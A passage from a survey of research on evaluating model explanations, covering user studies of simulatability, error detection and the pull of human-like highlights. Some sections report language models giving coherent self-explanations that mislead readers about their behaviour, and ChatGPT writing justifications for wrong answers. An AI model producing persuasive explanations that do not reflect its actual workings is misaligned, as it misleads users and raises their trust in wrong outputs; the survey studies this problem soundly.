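The existing descriptions get the highest possible similarity score, but the model trained to describe its own features scores slightly higher than they do on prediction. Li and colleagues attribute this to errors in the existing descriptions, which the model learned from. The two scores also rank the Instruct and 70B models in opposite orders. The prediction score has a weakness too, because it depends on how well the second model interprets a description.

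Li and colleagues used the same approach for the effect of hints. After training on examples of its own behaviour, Qwen3-8B correctly described what a hint would do to its answer 83.4% of the time, up from 8.9% before training. A Llama model trained to explain Qwen was correct 58.1% of the time. When the researchers instead replaced some of Qwen's internal activations, Qwen correctly predicted the result 64.0% of the time and Llama 54.1%. They take Qwen's advantage as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings.

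The result for hints may have a simpler explanation. The explainer starts as a copy of the model it describes, so it could predict the effect of a hint by answering the question itself, without any information about why the answer changes. Predicting the effect of replaced activations is harder that way, and Qwen's advantage over Llama was smaller on that task.

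## User studies on whether agreement makes explanations useful

People use explanations to predict what a model will do, notice when it is wrong, and make better decisions with its help. Similarity to a human explanation may help with some of these and not others. For example, a film-review classifier might rely on the word "cinema" and label "A lovely cinema, but a dreadful film" as positive. Highlighting "cinema" looks odd, but it makes the mistake easy to spot and helps a reader predict how the classifier will treat other reviews that mention a cinema. A person asked to justify the positive label would mark "lovely". Highlighting that word instead would get a better agreement score but make the mistake look more reasonable. If the classifier did rely on words like "lovely", the human-like highlight would also be more informative.

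### Predicting the model's output

Simulatability is how well someone who has seen an explanation can predict the model's outputs. In a *forward* test, people predict the model's output for a given input. In a *counterfactual* test, they see an input with the model's output and an explanation, then predict its output for an altered version of that input.

In *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, Nguyen (2018) ran a forward test with crowd workers. The workers saw film reviews, or posts from newsgroups about Christianity and atheism, with 10 or 20 words highlighted, and guessed which label a neural network had given. The instructions included cases where the network was wrong, so that workers wouldn't simply give the correct label. When the highlighted words were random, workers guessed right for 52% of the reviews and 62% of the posts. When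 LIME chose the words, they guessed right for 85% and 76%.

Nguyen then compared the workers' accuracy with a deletion measure similar to comprehensiveness. The rank correlations were between 0.15 and 0.37 for reviews and between −0.16 and 0.34 for posts. Passing a deletion test is therefore only weak evidence that an explanation will help people predict the model. Nguyen didn't calculate agreement scores, although Zaidan and colleagues had collected human highlights for the film reviews.

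Workers in this test saw the explanation of the output they had to guess, so the explanation could reveal the answer. A method that highlighted "terrific" whenever the network predicted "positive" would do well without showing how the network works. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed their tests to prevent this. In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the new cases again. Hase and Bansal also included equal numbers of right and wrong outputs of each class, so giving the correct label every time would not work.

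One study tested five explanation methods on 32 trained undergraduates, who made 2,166 predictions. Only two of the 20 reported changes in their accuracy were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on tables of personal data, where the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000. A method that shows a similar known case raised accuracy by 10 points in counterfactual tests. With 20 comparisons at the 5% level, one significant result is expected by chance. The confidence intervals also extended about 8 to 13 points on either side of each estimate, so the tests could easily have missed useful effects.

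Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". For text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Hase and Bansal therefore found no evidence that people can tell which explanations help them. This is a problem for learned scores because researchers usually fit them to such ratings.

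### Predicting a language model from what it writes

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied the counterfactual test to free-text explanations. Annotators read a question with the model's answer and explanation, then decided what answer the explanation implied for a related question. If it implied none, the researchers left that question out. For the rest, they calculated

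precision = (questions the model answered as people had inferred) / (questions for which people could infer an answer)

In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but when asked whether it is, GPT-4 answered "no". The explanation is coherent and factually correct, but it misleads readers about how GPT-4 will answer.

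On yes/no questions about general knowledge, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4, where 50% would be chance. Those figures are now dated. The more lasting result is that plausibility, which people rated separately, barely correlated with precision (0.01 to 0.02 across four explanations of the same question). Chen and colleagues argue that noise can't explain this, because the annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with one another at about 0.38. That comparison covers noise in the ratings but not in precision, which they estimated from at most ten related questions per explanation. Even so, the result doesn't support the idea that training a model to write explanations people like will make the model more predictable.

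In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) repeated the test with a comparison that Chen and colleagues did not make. Their 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions both with and without its explanation of the original answer. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and is far behind current models.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
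| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.21 | 4.38 |
| Correct predictions, all questions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Follow-up adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Follow-up written by GPT-3.5 | 56% | 54% |

Participants became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people predict the model, but the overall gain is about 15 correct predictions in 700, which could be chance. Explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a persuasive detail led people to predict wrongly. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant wrongly predicted from this that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

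Language models acting as users gained far more from the explanations than people did, about 15 points for a stronger model and 31 for a weaker one. Part of this gain may have come from attempting more questions, since the models could decline to predict. On the questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A researcher who tested the explanations only on language models would have greatly overestimated their value to people.

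### Noticing errors

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested nine explanation methods, two of them random, on three tasks. In the first, participants saw the same text with highlights from two classifiers and chose the more reasonable classifier, without knowing that one was much less accurate. In the second, they saw only three highlighted fragments and guessed the predicted class. In the third, they saw an uncertain prediction with fragments for and against it, and decided which class was correct. A confident answer scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and a less confident answer scored 0.5 or −0.5. The table gives average scores for product reviews, then for scientific abstracts.

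| Method | Find the better classifier | Guess the prediction | Decide an uncertain case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 / −0.11 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 0.05 / 0.01 |
| LIME | −0.02 / 0.03 | 0.69 / 0.70 | 0.02 / −0.02 |
| Relevance propagation, phrases | −0.07 / 0.12 | 0.26 / 0.44 | 0.08 / 0.17 |

LIME is by far the best of these at conveying what the classifier predicted, but it is no better than random words at helping people make decisions. In the third task, participants mostly followed the classifier's predictions. For product reviews, LIME scored 0.50 when the classifier was right and −0.45 when it was wrong, and random words scored almost the same (0.53 and −0.43).

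LIME's success at the second task may also depend on people seeing the words it selects as they guess. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) tested explanations by giving them to student models only while the models learned to imitate a classifier, as Fernandes and colleagues did. LIME was among the least effective methods in that test.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) reports 19 studies of errors in image classification, with 50 participants each. The studies covered four explanation methods, two that produce heat maps and two that match parts of the photograph to parts of training photographs. Most of the studies used photographs of birds, because few people can name the species unaided, and Kim and colleagues also hid the species names. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they believed it. In another,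 they saw four predictions with explanations and picked the correct one.

| Method | Believed when right (%) | Believed when wrong (%) | Picked the right one of four (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM (heat map) | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |
| BagNet (heat map) | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| ProtoPNet (matching parts) | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree (matching parts) | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |

The last column covers photographs that the classifier got right. When the classifier was wrong, participants picked the right species 26% of the time with Grad-CAM and 32% with BagNet, compared with 25% expected from random guessing.

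A prediction that people believe after seeing Grad-CAM's explanation is only slightly more likely to be right than one picked at random. Suppose a classifier is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. At the rates in the table, people would believe 579 of the right predictions and 134 of the wrong ones, so 81% of the predictions they believed would be right, compared with 80% of all predictions. Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations make people trust predictions even when they are wrong. But they had no group without explanations, so we can't tell how many participants would have believed the predictions anyway.

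They also scored the Grad-CAM heat maps with IoU and two versions of the pointing game. These scores barely correlated with participants' confidence in a prediction and had no meaningful relationship with their choices among four options. This is direct evidence against using overlap to predict usefulness, but the scores measure how well a heat map locates the object. Mohseni and colleagues found that masks drawn by ten people predict ratings better than an object's outline does.

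### Replacing machine explanations with human ones

The studies by Chen et al. and Kim et al. correlate plausibility or overlap with an outcome, and the other studies so far measure neither. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (Pafla, Larson and Hancock, 2024) varied human-likeness directly by giving some users human explanations and others machine explanations.

The researchers first had 40 people answer questions about short passages and explain their answers, either by highlighting words or in writing. They then produced machine highlights for a BERT model's answers with two gradient-based methods, conservative LRP and integrated gradients. On the words people had highlighted, the average machine score was only 16% to 24% of the maximum, so the human and machine highlights were very different. To make the machine highlights look more human, the researchers showed only the 15 top-scoring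 words, about as many as people had marked.

Another 136 people then judged whether each of eight answers was correct. Half were wrong. Each participant saw only one type of explanation, or none. Pafla and colleagues told everyone that the explanations came from an AI, so that a preference for human authors couldn't affect the results.

Participants found human highlights more helpful than machine ones, but did not judge the answers significantly better when shown the human highlights. Integrated gradients got the lowest scores for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet participants who saw its explanations had the highest accuracy. People who saw no explanation did better than those who saw human highlights, conservative LRP or ChatGPT's explanations. Higher trust in the AI and higher satisfaction with the explanations were both associated with lower accuracy.

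The ranking is uncertain because the groups were small. With about 15 people per explanation type and eight answers each, the study could reliably detect only differences of a dozen points or more. It provides good evidence that human highlights can seem more helpful without producing a large improvement, but only weak evidence that they do harm. Users also rated highlighting only the answer in the passage about as helpful as the human highlights, so they may just have liked being shown where to look.

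### Why a human-like explanation can raise trust in wrong outputs

Pafla and colleagues suggest that users, who can't see the model's calculations, compare the highlights with their own idea of what is relevant and trust the answer if the two match. They call this *explanation confirmation bias*. In one of their examples, BERT is asked what title Genghis Khan received posthumously. It answers "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", and the highlights include "posthumously declared". Those words look like the right evidence, but the title given in the passage is Khagan.

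A text generator can produce such a match for almost any answer. Pafla and colleagues told ChatGPT, which had no access to BERT's calculations, to explain why "the provided answer is correct" even when it was wrong. Training on human highlights might have a similar effect, since Strout and colleagues noticed that their network tended to select sentences that supported its wrong labels.

Whether extra trust does harm depends on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of outputs that are right, and suppose that an explanation raises users' acceptance of right outputs by a and of wrong outputs by b. If users only have to accept or reject each output, then

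change in correct decisions = p × a − (1 − p) × b

If an explanation makes people accept 10 percentage points more of a model's correct and incorrect predictions alike, their accuracy doesn't change when the model is right half the time (p = 0.5), as in Pafla and colleagues' study. When p is 0.9, their accuracy rises by 8 points (9 − 1), although they are no better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The negative link between trust and accuracy may therefore not hold for a more accurate model. The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, whereas the harm from accepting one wrong diagnosis could outweigh the benefit of many correct decisions.

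### The case for familiar explanations

An explanation can be faithful and still be useless to the person reading it. In Nguyen's experiment, the network assigned a post from the atheism newsgroup to Christianity, and the highlighted words included "thanks", "question" and "seminary". The explanation did well on the deletion test, and all the highlighted words were more common in the Christianity newsgroup. Workers had no way of knowing this and guessed that the network had predicted atheism. Most workers also guessed wrong for a film review whose highlights included "quentin" and "clint", which the network had learned to associate with praise. A human-like explanation, however, would not have told them what the network relied on.

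People also reject explanations that look senseless. Some of Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants said they had marked down highlights with strange boundaries, such as one that split the phrase "greedy algorithm". Familiar explanations may save time. Pafla and colleagues' participants judged answers faster with human highlights than with integrated gradients, but they were just as fast when only the answer was highlighted. People also value having an explanation. On average, Kim and colleagues' participants wanted a model without explanations to be 6% more accurate before they would choose it over one with explanations for low-risk uses, and 11% more accurate for high-risk ones.

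Pruthi and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the *content* of human explanations can be useful. They trained student models on film reviews that people had labelled, with or without Zaidan and colleagues' highlights. With 600 reviews, the highlights raised accuracy on new reviews from 75.5% to 81.5%. The student models did worse as the researchers randomly removed more of the highlights. But these models were trained to predict *people's* labels, so it makes sense that people's reasons helped. The same highlights would be less useful for predicting the output of a classifier that relies on the word "quentin".

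Developers can make the form of an explanation familiar without changing what it reports, for example by highlighting whole phrases instead of fragments or limiting the number of words. Nguyen suggests also showing how the influential words are distributed across the classes. The workers could then have seen why "thanks" counted towards Christianity, and the explanation would still have named the word that the network used.
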